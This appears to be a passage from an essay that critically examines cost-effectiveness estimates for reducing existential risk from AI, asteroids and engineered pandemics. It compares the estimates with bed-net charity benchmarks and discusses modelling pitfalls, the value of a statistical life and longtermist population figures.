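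The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later brought together a group of sceptics and a group of people concerned about AI to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and that neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known within a few years, and expected the answer to one of the best to narrow the gap by about 1 percentage point. GiveWell's estimates of malaria deaths, by contrast, can change a lot when it uses new sources.

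### The effect of one more dollar

Modellers have neither a trial nor a good survey from which to estimate the fraction of the risk removed, so some have turned to theory. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the best-known approach in 2014. It applies to problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they cannot guess even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

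The model treats a problem's difficulty as a fixed amount of spending. The problem is completely solved once total spending reaches that amount, and not solved at all before then. Nobody knows the amount in advance, so Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling of total spending the same chance of solving the problem.

If solving a problem could cost anything from $100 million to $1 trillion, the range covers four tenfold steps. Treating the steps as equally likely gives each a 25% chance of containing the true cost. The first step, from $100 million to $1 billion, takes $900 million to cover, and the second, from $1 billion to $10 billion, takes $9 billion. On average, a dollar in the second step therefore adds a tenth as much chance of success as a dollar in the first.

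In symbols, let x be the lowest plausible difficulty, y the highest and z the total spent. The chance of having solved the problem by the time spending reaches z is

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that the next dollar solves it is the slope of that curve, 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). Because z is in the denominator, returns fall in proportion to the money already spent.

If z dollars have already failed, the modeller also learns that the difficulty is greater than z. Removing the possibilities below z changes the chance per dollar to 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). In the example, the next $10 million has about a 0.14% chance of success after $1 billion of failure, and about 0.02% after $10 billion. The drop is less than tenfold because ruling out the easier possibilities makes each of the harder ones more likely. Starting from a Pareto distribution instead also gives a chance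 per dollar with a factor of 1/z. It is α/z, where the constant α describes how quickly the probability thins out at high difficulties.

The model can give surprisingly optimistic results. If $1 billion has already been spent without success, the model gives the next $1 billion a 10% chance of solving the problem. If a solution would remove all of the AI risk, the expected fraction removed is 10%, ten times the more favourable figure in the worked example. But the model assumes that enough money will solve the problem. A modeller who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that money can solve it before dangerous systems arrive has to cut the 10% to 1%.

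Cotton-Barratt names several cases where the assumption fails. Part of the work may be routine and have a known cost, so there is no chance of success until someone has paid for it. There may be a slow but certain method, in which case the probability of success is concentrated around that method's cost. Researchers can also often see that a solution is not close. For example, another $100 will plainly not produce a fusion reactor today, although the formula gives it a small chance.

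A more basic objection is that the assumption already contains the result. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that returns are logarithmic only if a problem's importance and tractability stay the same as spending grows. Nothing guarantees that tractability, which is roughly how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve, stays constant. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* argues for the more hopeful view in its title, but it also describes how returns could be worse than logarithmic. If the most promising lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude better than the rest, researchers who pursue them first will make most of the possible progress early, and later work will add little.

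The model of a single problem also fits AI safety poorly, since partial progress may reduce the risk. Cotton-Barratt extended the analysis to fields made up of many one-off problems, which seems a closer match. It is still unclear what to count in z. If AI companies have spent ten times as much on relevant research as charitable funders have, including that money in z cuts the estimated return on the next grant by roughly a factor of ten.

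Money also doesn't turn into research at a constant rate. Attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety lacked talent more than funding. As saulius notes, dividing a charity's impact by its budget gives the effect of the average dollar, which can be much larger than the effect of an additional dollar if the charity can't find people to hire. Cotton-Barratt offers the model only as a starting point for people who don't know where to begin, and that seems right. The model is a reasonable guide to how returns decline as a field grows, but the initial returns depend on what the modeller believes about the hardest plausible case and whether the problem is solvable at all.

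### What would have happened anyway

The baseline risk depends on what everyone else will do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, but only five if others adopted "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe here means at least about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of extinction risk.

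Some of the highest individual forecasts assume that other people won't reduce the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. But the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A modeller who starts from a forecast like Williams's credits the project with removing some risk that governments would have removed anyway. If other people's efforts would halve the 10% risk in the worked example, the cost per life doubles to $250.

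A discovery funded by a research grant would usually have been made later anyway. A grant that brings a safety method forward by two years prevents a catastrophe only if the method would otherwise have come too late, perhaps because a company would already have released a dangerous system without it. GiveWell can at least ask the Global Fund what it plans to buy, but nobody can say who would have had a particular research idea next, or when.

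### How long a reduction lasts

GiveWell's field studies show how much protection a net still gives in its third year, but a safety method may stop working when developers build AI in a new way, and a new government may repeal a law. Taken at face value, the panel's forecasts for rapid progress put 1 of the 10 percentage points of risk before the end of 2030, 4 between then and 2050, and 5 in the second half of the century. A method that stops working after 2030 can reduce only the first of those points. If it removes 1% of that point, the cost per life rises from $125 to $1,250.

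A short-lived safety method could still be very valuable if the danger is concentrated in one period, such as the first few years in which AI systems are more capable than people. Getting through that period might leave humanity safe for good. If the danger returns with each new generation of systems, the same method only postpones the catastrophe. The difference matters more when a model counts future people, because postponing a catastrophe saves far fewer of them than permanently reducing the risk.

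### The chance of doing harm

In a health model, drawbacks usually take a percentage off the result, but work on AI risk could plausibly make the risk larger. Research meant to make AI systems safe may also make them more reliable and so easier to sell, which could speed up the development of dangerous ones. Training programmes may supply AI companies with staff. One respondent to the summit survey thought most AI safety fellowships work as internship programmes for the companies, but did not object to this.

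Leaving harm out of a model sets its probability to zero. Suppose instead that a $1 billion programme has a 60% chance of reducing a 10% risk by 1% of its size and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.2% of the risk, which raises the cost per life from $125 to $625. If the chance of helping is 55%, the cost is $1,250. At 50% the programme does no good on average, and below that the funder would do better to keep the money. A change of five percentage points can therefore double the cost per life or eliminate the benefit, and no one could justify such a precise estimate with evidence.

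### Ranges in place of single numbers

Because these guesses are so uncertain, many modellers enter a range for each input instead of one number. Guesstimate, a spreadsheet, and Squiggle, a small programming language, are built for this. Both can use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The modeller gets a spread of results and their average. GiveWell's table for Ituri shows the effect of changing one input at a time, whereas a simulation varies all of them together, so it includes cases where several guesses are wrong in the same direction.

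When the input ranges are wide, a few very high results determine most of the average. Suppose a model multiplies three unrelated inputs, and the modeller is 90% sure that each lies within a factor of ten of its central guess. If the uncertainty in each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, multiplying the three central guesses gives the median result, and the mean is about 19 times higher. About 89% of the simulated results fall below that mean, and the top 1% contribute more than half of it.

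A low guess can take very little away from an average, because a probability cannot fall below zero. The two ends of the tournament's forecasts, one in a million and 37%, average 18.5%. Changing the one in a million to zero barely changes that average, while halving the 37% halves it. The expected value of AI safety work therefore depends heavily on the top of each range, where modellers have the least evidence. They also have to cut the ranges off somewhere, because neither the risk nor the fraction removed can exceed 100%, and the cutoff they choose affects the answer.

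If the inputs are unrelated, a modeller can find the mean result without a simulation by multiplying the inputs' means. But a person's "best guess" is often closer to a median, and multiplying medians can give a far lower result. The inputs may also be related. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely may think so because the technical problem is very hard, and would then expect a grant to remove less of the risk. A model that draws the two numbers separately will include cases where the risk is very high but easy to reduce, which push up the average.

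When the inputs are uncertain, it is also safer to average the good done per dollar and convert the result to a cost per life at the end than to average the cost per life directly. Suppose a donor thinks the two versions of the worked example are equally likely. The average of $125 and $125,000 is about $62,600 per life. But the $1 billion would save either 8 million lives or 8,000, which averages to about 4 million, or $250 per life. The donor needs the $250 figure, because they spend $1 billion either way and want to know how many lives to expect from it. Averaging the cost per life also fails if the programme might achieve nothing, because the cost per life is then infinite.

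A similar problem arises when the cost is uncertain. Imagine a project that will produce 10 units of good and cost either $1 million or $10 million, with equal probability. The good per million dollars is either 10 units or 1, which averages 5.5. Dividing the 10 units by the average cost gives only 1.8. A funder who has promised to finish the project whatever it costs should use 1.8, because many such projects would together produce about 1.8 units per million dollars spent. The 5.5 is right for a funder who will spend a fixed $1 million, however much of the work that covers.

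A simulation covers only the uncertainty its author puts into it. If the formula has no term for harm, every run will show a benefit. To guard against a badly built model, saulius suggests building several that work in different ways and checking whether they agree. This test works better for bed nets than for AI risk, where separate models are likely to take their baseline from the same few surveys.

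## The first cost-effectiveness estimates for reducing extinction risk

The earliest estimates for reducing extinction risk took a few lines of multiplication, with a single number for each input. They were mostly meant to show that such risks deserved more money, not to choose between grants. Richard Posner, an American federal judge, made that case for asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He argued that all four warranted more thought and response than they were getting, as Parson (2007) recounts in *The Big One*.

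Posner used ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He multiplied the harm a catastrophe would do by its probability, then compared the result with the cost of preventing it. He did not want the decision to rest on this calculation alone, but he thought it would be mad to buy an expensive defence without doing it.

*How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) collects figures that show how the method works for asteroids. Past impacts suggest about a 1-in-5,000 chance per century of a collision with an object 1 to 10 km across. NASA estimated in 1992 that such a collision could kill a quarter of humanity, which Newberry takes as 1.9 billion people. Multiplying the chance by the death toll gives 380,000 expected deaths per century, or 3,800 a year. At $9 million per life, roughly the value governments use, removing the risk would be worth up to $34 billion a year,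 without counting future generations.

Posner's accelerator example has a much weaker basis. Some people feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, on Long Island, might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of quarks that could convert the whole planet into the same dense matter. According to The Harvard Crimson, Posner calculated about 600 expected deaths over a decade. With 6 billion people alive, that implies a 1-in-10-million chance of catastrophe. The newspaper asked Harvard's experimental physicists whether the calculation was right, and they unanimously said no.

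Other physicists had used astronomical evidence to argue that the chance of a strangelet disaster was below 1 in 50 million. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance would mean 120 expected deaths. But that figure is only an upper limit, and some of the physicists thought that theory ruled out the catastrophe altogether. Scientists can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact from the frequency of past impacts, whereas the probability someone assigns to a strangelet disaster depends mostly on how much they trust the physicists.

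### Asteroids at $2.50 per life-year

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, added the lives of everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. His example was a system to detect and deflect asteroids over the next century, and it needs only five inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the system | $20 billion |
| Chance of an extinction-level impact in the century | 1 in 1 million |
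| Share of that risk removed | 50% |
| Population if humanity survives | 10 billion |
| How long humanity would otherwise last | 1.6 million years |

Ten billion people living for 1.6 million years make 1.6 × 10^16 life-years. The system lowers the chance of losing them by 1 in 2 million, so it saves 8 billion life-years in expectation. Dividing $20 billion by 8 billion gives $2.50 per life-year. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, quote the $2.50 but give the cost as $1 billion, which would make it about 13 cents.)

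The cost per life-year is low because the model assumes a human future of 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* survived. If it counted only the 10 billion people alive at the time of the impact, each with 40 years left to live, the system would save 200,000 life-years at $100,000 each. With a human future of 1,000 years, the cost would be $4,000 per life-year. Philosophers and economists dispute both how long the future will be and whether to count it this way, but no other input in the table could change the result by a factor of 40,000.

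The 50% is an untested round number that others have reused. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* combines it with a cost of $250 million a year. That cost comes from a 2010 report on finding asteroids at least 140 metres across and testing a deflection, whereas an extinction-level asteroid would be about 10 km across.

Newberry redid the calculation with the money that governments had actually spent on asteroid surveys. To compare the two estimates, the table converts Matheny's life-years into lives of 80 years:

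| | Plan proposed in 2007 | Surveys up to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 billion | $600 million |
| Chance of a very large impact in a century | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Chance that such an impact means extinction | 100% | 1% |
| Chance that the programme averts the harm | 50% | 5% |
| Future lives at stake | 200 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Cost per life saved | $200 | $18,000 |

The surveys cost far less than Matheny's system, but the cost per life is 90 times higher, mainly because Newberry assumes that people would probably survive even a very large impact. The 1% and 5% figures are also placeholders.

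Matheny's probability is also out of date, because the surveys have now tracked more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across and very probably all of those over 10 km. Newberry puts the remaining chance of an extinction-level impact this century at about 1 in 150 million. On Newberry's figures, spending $1.2 billion to eliminate that risk would work out at just under $1,800 per life. But that calculation assumes that every such impact would cause human extinction. Using the same 1% chance as before raises the cost to about $180,000 per life.

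There is still a case for looking for smaller asteroids, though no longer at a cost of a few dollars. UVA Darden's *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection* reports that adding the NEO Surveyor, a space telescope proposed for 2027, makes sense if one values each life at more than $3 million.

### Three guesses at the risk from engineered disease

The risk from asteroids is unusually easy to estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* (2013) calls it "extremely quantifiable", since astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist and count how many they have found. Nobody can do the same for diseases that people might one day engineer as weapons, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that risk in three ways.

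The World Bank had estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed it would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a disease to get past medical defences. That is a good reason to choose a number below 20%, but not to choose 1% rather than 5% or 0.1%.

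Their formula is

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N the expected number of catastrophes in a century, L the life-years lost in each and R the share of the risk removed. For extinction they rounded Matheny's 1.6 × 10^16 life-years down to 10^16. Only N differs between the models:

1. **A survey.** People at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave median estimates of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 and 0.05% for extinction from a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used these as the two ends of a range, although only the 2% refers to engineered disease.
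2. **Laboratory research.** An official risk assessment had put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an American laboratory accident, in research on dangerous pathogens, at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.
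3. **A power law.** In past data on chemical and biological terrorism, an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. Extending that pattern gives any one attack a 0.0014% chance of killing more than 5 billion people. With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

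The power law estimate depends on a pattern in fairly small attacks holding even for attacks that would kill everyone in the world. Terrorism and war are separate dangers, so one could add the two results, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie used them as the ends of a range.

| Model | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year | With future benefits and costs discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
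| Survey | 0.05%–2% | $0.125–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016%–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Power law | 0.005%–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

The highest cost in the third column is nearly 13,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie still concluded firmly that reducing extinction risk is more cost-effective than preventing smaller biological attacks. By the same method, preventing an attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year, which is more than 100 times their most pessimistic figure for extinction. They intended the calculation to influence how governments divide biosecurity budgets, and they recommended more research before anyone spent large sums based on such unreliable evidence.

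The last column largely excludes distant generations, which makes the conclusion much less secure. Rich countries typically consider up to $100,000 per year of healthy life a reasonable price, and only the survey model's cost stays below that. Millett and Snyder-Beattie maintain that reducing extinction risk is still a better use of biosecurity money than preventing small attacks, but the laboratory model's discounted range overlaps with the range for attacks that kill tens of thousands.

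*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* soon used Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% reduction in risk for a project costing $1 billion a year, although their $250 billion came to $2.5 billion a year. It also applied the 1% to extinction risk in general, whereas they chose it for disease.

### The first AI models

Several people tried to model AI safety around the same time. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, proposed a model that would allow for different possible arrival dates for human-level AI and for diminishing returns to further work. *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016) presented a spreadsheet for comparing quite different causes, including their effects on the far future.

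The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a group of volunteers who spent the first months of 2017 deciding where to give £10,000. They built models of four organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at the time did technical research on AI safety. Like other models of the time, their MIRI model calculated costs per researcher. *quant model for ai safety donations*, an online discussion, describes how to turn this into a cost-effectiveness estimate by dividing the amount one researcher lowers the risk by the cost of a researcher. The Oxford group estimated that a MIRI researcher would cost $1.8 million over a career, with a range of $1 million to $3 million. If, purely for illustration, each researcher lowered extinction risk by one in a million, $1.8 million would save an expected 7,000 of the 7 billion people then alive, at about $260 each.

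In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, Sittler and Jacob L, who led the project, call the models "extremely speculative" and say that the team built them in the last few weeks of the project. Members settled the final inputs in a session of about six hours. The estimates for the four organisations differed by two orders of magnitude, and the money went to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

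Barry and Melchin, summer research fellows at the Centre for Effective Altruism, built a more ambitious "causal network" model in the same period. They linked charities to one another's side effects. Cash transfers, for example, raise consumption, which adds to carbon emissions, which slightly raises existential risk. One branch covered research on existential risk in general, including AI, and its arithmetic is simple:

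- The chance of an existential catastrophe by 2050 is 7%.
- If 10,000 researchers worked for a decade, they would halve it, so each year of one researcher's work removes 0.000035 percentage points.
- A researcher costs $50,000 a year.
- Extinction would cost 7 billion people 25 years of healthy life each, or 175 billion years in all.

A year of healthy life therefore costs roughly 80 cents, counting only people already alive. Under Barry and Melchin's default settings, it costs $16 through deworming and about $500 through cash transfers.

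A commenter objected that $50,000 was too low, perhaps by a factor of ten, partly because doubling the money does not nearly double the research. One of the modellers agreed that it should be higher. He had been comfortable leaving it low because an extra researcher probably achieves more in a small field than the average researcher would in a field of 10,000. At $500,000, the cost rises to roughly $10 per year of healthy life, slightly below the figure for deworming.

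The published results are also inconsistent. The inputs above imply that $1 million of research lowers the risk by 0.0007 percentage points, or 0.07 basis points. Elsewhere, the same write-up gives a figure of 0.05 percentage points, about 70 times as much. At the higher rate, $140 million would eliminate all existential risk if returns stayed constant.

Some of these inputs are out of date. MIRI has largely given up technical research for advocacy on AI governance, according to the EA Crux Project's *MIRI*, so the cost of a researcher's career is a poor guide to what a donation to it now achieves. Using the cost of a whole career also assumes that there is time to complete one, and if dangerous systems arrive soon, much of that work will come too late. The 7% figure has held up better, but only because opinion still varies so widely. It is higher than the 2026 expert panel's medians for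 an AI catastrophe by 2050 but well below the probability that many people in AI safety assign to one over the whole century.

### Whether the conclusion survives large errors

All these models combine an estimate of risk, taken from history or opinion, with a round-number guess at how much of that risk the money would remove. The estimated cost-effectiveness is so high that errors in the guesses hardly seem to matter. Beckstead, Singer and Wage make the general argument that extinction would be so bad that even a very small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Barry and Melchin thought that work on existential risk would be more cost-effective than the alternatives even if their estimates were wrong by orders of magnitude.

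That inference is valid if the combined error is smaller than the margin over the next-best use of the money. The margin depends on what that use is. GiveWell's figure of $3,700 per life saved in Ituri is about $60 per life-year, if each person saved lives another 60 years. The table compares each early estimate with that $60 and with the $100,000 per life-year that rich countries will pay. The figures are not adjusted for inflation or for the difference between life-years and years of healthy life.

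| Estimate | Times better than rich-country health care | Times better than bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence (2007) | 40,000 | 24 |
| Biosecurity, survey | 20,000–800,000 | 12–480 |
| Biosecurity, laboratory research | 60–3,200 | 0.04–1.9 |
| Biosecurity, power law | 2,000–5,600 | 1.2–3.3 |
| Existential-risk research, causal network | 120,000 | 73 |

Errors in different inputs multiply, so if three inputs are each ten times too favourable, the result is 1,000 times too favourable. Most of the margins over rich-country health care are larger than that, which gives governments some reason to spend more on these risks, but none of the margins over bed nets are. Two of the three biosecurity models show little or no advantage over nets, even when they include more than a million years of future generations.

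Some errors do cancel. If health systems cost half of the assumed $250 billion, preventing small attacks and preventing extinction would each cost half as much, and their ranking would stay the same. The value of the future also cancels when a funder compares two projects that both reduce extinction risk. It then favors neither project, so the choice depends on the size of the risk each one addresses and the fraction of that risk it removes, the two inputs with the least evidence behind them.

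A large margin also doesn't help if one of the inputs should be zero. If theory excludes strangelets, closing the collider saves nobody, however many people the future holds. If attackers can design a disease to defeat any ordinary health system, the 1% may be zero as well. In the asteroid and biosecurity estimates, the margin comes almost entirely from future generations, so it is only as reliable as that one input. Alexandrie and Eden raise a different objection in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which groups Matheny's estimate with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's as versions of "the long-run argument". They argue that in standard population models other interventions can have lasting benefits too, so reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective.

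Errors of the necessary size do happen. Barry and Melchin say they found a fair number of mistakes of a few orders of magnitude while building their model. The factor-of-70 discrepancy that remained in their write-up is about as large as the model's whole margin over bed nets.

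## The value assigned to preventing extinction

After choosing a baseline risk and the fraction of it that a project removes, a modeller still has to decide what avoiding the catastrophe is worth. Some models include only the roughly 8 billion people alive now. Others also include everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, which can multiply the benefit by a factor of about ten thousand to a hundred trillion or more.

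### What a government would pay to protect its own citizens

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or by looking at the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. US government agencies use figures of around $10 million.

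In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

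Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With inputs they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

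The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that might be ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. The calculation also supports AI work less directly than it may seem to, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the about $320 billion in spending they list. Most of the rest is for pandemics, and they argue that the pandemic spending would be worth its cost even if it only prevented outbreaks as bad as Covid-19.

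In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He first calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove the risk. For comparison, Americans lost about 4% of GDP in limiting a Covid-19 mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

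Willingness to pay sets a ceiling. How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves, which Jones models with an equation that can be written as

remaining risk = δ(1 − φ) + δφ(1 − ξ)^G

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would remove, and G is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, δ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the catastrophe would come after ten years. Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year in this case. He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65.1% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%. Jones assigns no value to future generations in either the baseline case or the simulations.

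However, the figures in the March 2025 version of the paper are inconsistent. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP but removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year. If the cost of all ten years is included, the first dollar spent in the baseline case returns about 42 cents, and the best policy is to spend nothing.

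With the corrected cost, spending is worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best policy would be to spend about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's argument therefore still works for people who think the risk is as high as those researchers do, but it is less robust to low estimates of the risk than the simulations suggest.

Both calculations depend on a guess about how much spending reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. Jones assumes in the baseline case that a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, removes 0.25 points. On these assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's package is 28 times as effective per dollar.

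### Why $10 million is the wrong comparison for a donor

GiveWell's nets in Ituri save a life for $3,700, while an American agency would pay $10 million, about 2,700 times as much. A programme can therefore pass a government's test easily and still be a poor use of a donation. Shulman and Thornley's package would save about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Their best guess is that it would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would reduce the cost to $16,000 per life. Jones's baseline implies about $1.4 million per life, even if American spending protected all 8 billion people.

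One reply is that governments and donors face different choices. The American government spends most of its budget on Americans, and the alternative to this package is usually another domestic programme, such as safer roads. Shulman and Thornley claim that preventing catastrophes would save American lives more cheaply than many of those programmes. They don't claim that it would save lives more cheaply than bed nets, and their argument gives a donor who is free to help anyone no reason to switch from bed nets.

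A second reply is that AI work might still be more cost-effective than nets, because the first billion dollars given to a small field could achieve far more per dollar than a national programme. The worked example that came to $125 per life assumed that a one-off $1 billion would remove 1% of a 10% risk. Gregory Lewis was much less optimistic in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He assumed a 1% risk over the century and a project that would cost $1 billion every year to remove 1% of it. Counting 7.6 billion people with 32.5 years left each, he estimated a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year. That figure seems to be a direct average of the cost per life-year. Dividing the cost by the expected number of life-years saved in his model, 330,000 per $1 billion, gives about $3,000 instead. Nets cost about $60 per life-year, so AI work would need to be about 50 times more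 effective than Lewis assumed to match them.

Timing also matters if only people alive today are counted. Many of them will have died of other causes by 2070, and the rest will have fewer years left, so preventing a catastrophe then is worth less than preventing one now.

Living people might also have much more to lose than their normal lifespans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that some of them could survive long enough to benefit from technologies that extend life enormously, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. This raises the value of preventing extinction, but it also gives living people a reason to want those technologies sooner, even if that means somewhat less safety.

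### Adding people who do not exist yet

Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on people who may live far in the future, get much larger numbers. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion biological humans, 10^23 people could live there at once. If people instead ran simulated minds on computers built around the stars, the supercluster could support about 10^38 lives every century.

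Bostrom concludes that every second of delay in settling space wastes more than ten trillion potential lives. He argues that extinction would be far worse because it would lose all future lives, while a delay of some years is short compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

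These figures count the people who could live, but a model needs the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give three estimates. The lowest, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years at about its present size. The middle one, 10^18, comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system. Their main estimate is 10^24, and they think any reasonable figure is at least that high. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way would alone contribute 10^32.

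They apply these figures to AI, assuming a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they consider very conservative. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of that risk, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points (a tenth of a basis point). The table holds the spending and the risk reduction fixed and varies only the number of lives at stake.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Cost per life |
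|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | $12,500 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted estimate | 10^14 | $1 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low estimate | 10^18 | $0.0001 |
| Bostrom, biological humans at one time | 10^23 | $10^−9 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | 10^24 | $10^−10 |
| Bostrom, simulated minds in one century | 10^38 | $10^−24 |

The programme costs more than three times as much per life as the nets if only living people are counted, but it is 3,700 times cheaper under the restricted estimate. The assumptions about AI and about what the money does are the same in both cases.

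Shulman and Thornley think a democracy could not act on such numbers. A government that accepted them would have to impose severe hardship on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would remove it. They also object to calculating a cost per life-year that includes future generations and then comparing it with a threshold that governments set without counting those generations. Their example is Matheny's case for asteroid defence, at $2.50 per life-year.

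### When the danger continues

The table assumes that people who avoid one catastrophe will have the whole future. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this. The simplest model in his paper *High risk, low reward* gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries in total, including this one. Halving this century's risk to 10% adds a 10% chance of those five centuries, which is worth half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, surviving this one gives humanity an expected 50 centuries, but halving this century's risk adds only a 1% chance of them, which is again worth half a century. In general, removing a fraction f of one century's risk is worth f centuries, however high the risk is, so even eliminating it completely is worth only one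 century.

Many people want to spend more on reducing existential risk because they think the risk is high. In this model, a high continuing risk makes reducing it more valuable but also makes the future shorter, and the two effects cancel. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries.

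Greaves and MacAskill's AI programme costs $10,000 × r per life saved, assuming 10 billion lives per century and a constant extinction risk of r per century. That is $2,000 at a risk of 20%, $100 at 1%, and $10 at 0.1%. At 20% the programme still beats the nets, but only by a factor of about two, so the ranking would reverse if the guess that $1 billion averts 1% of the risk were too high by more than that.

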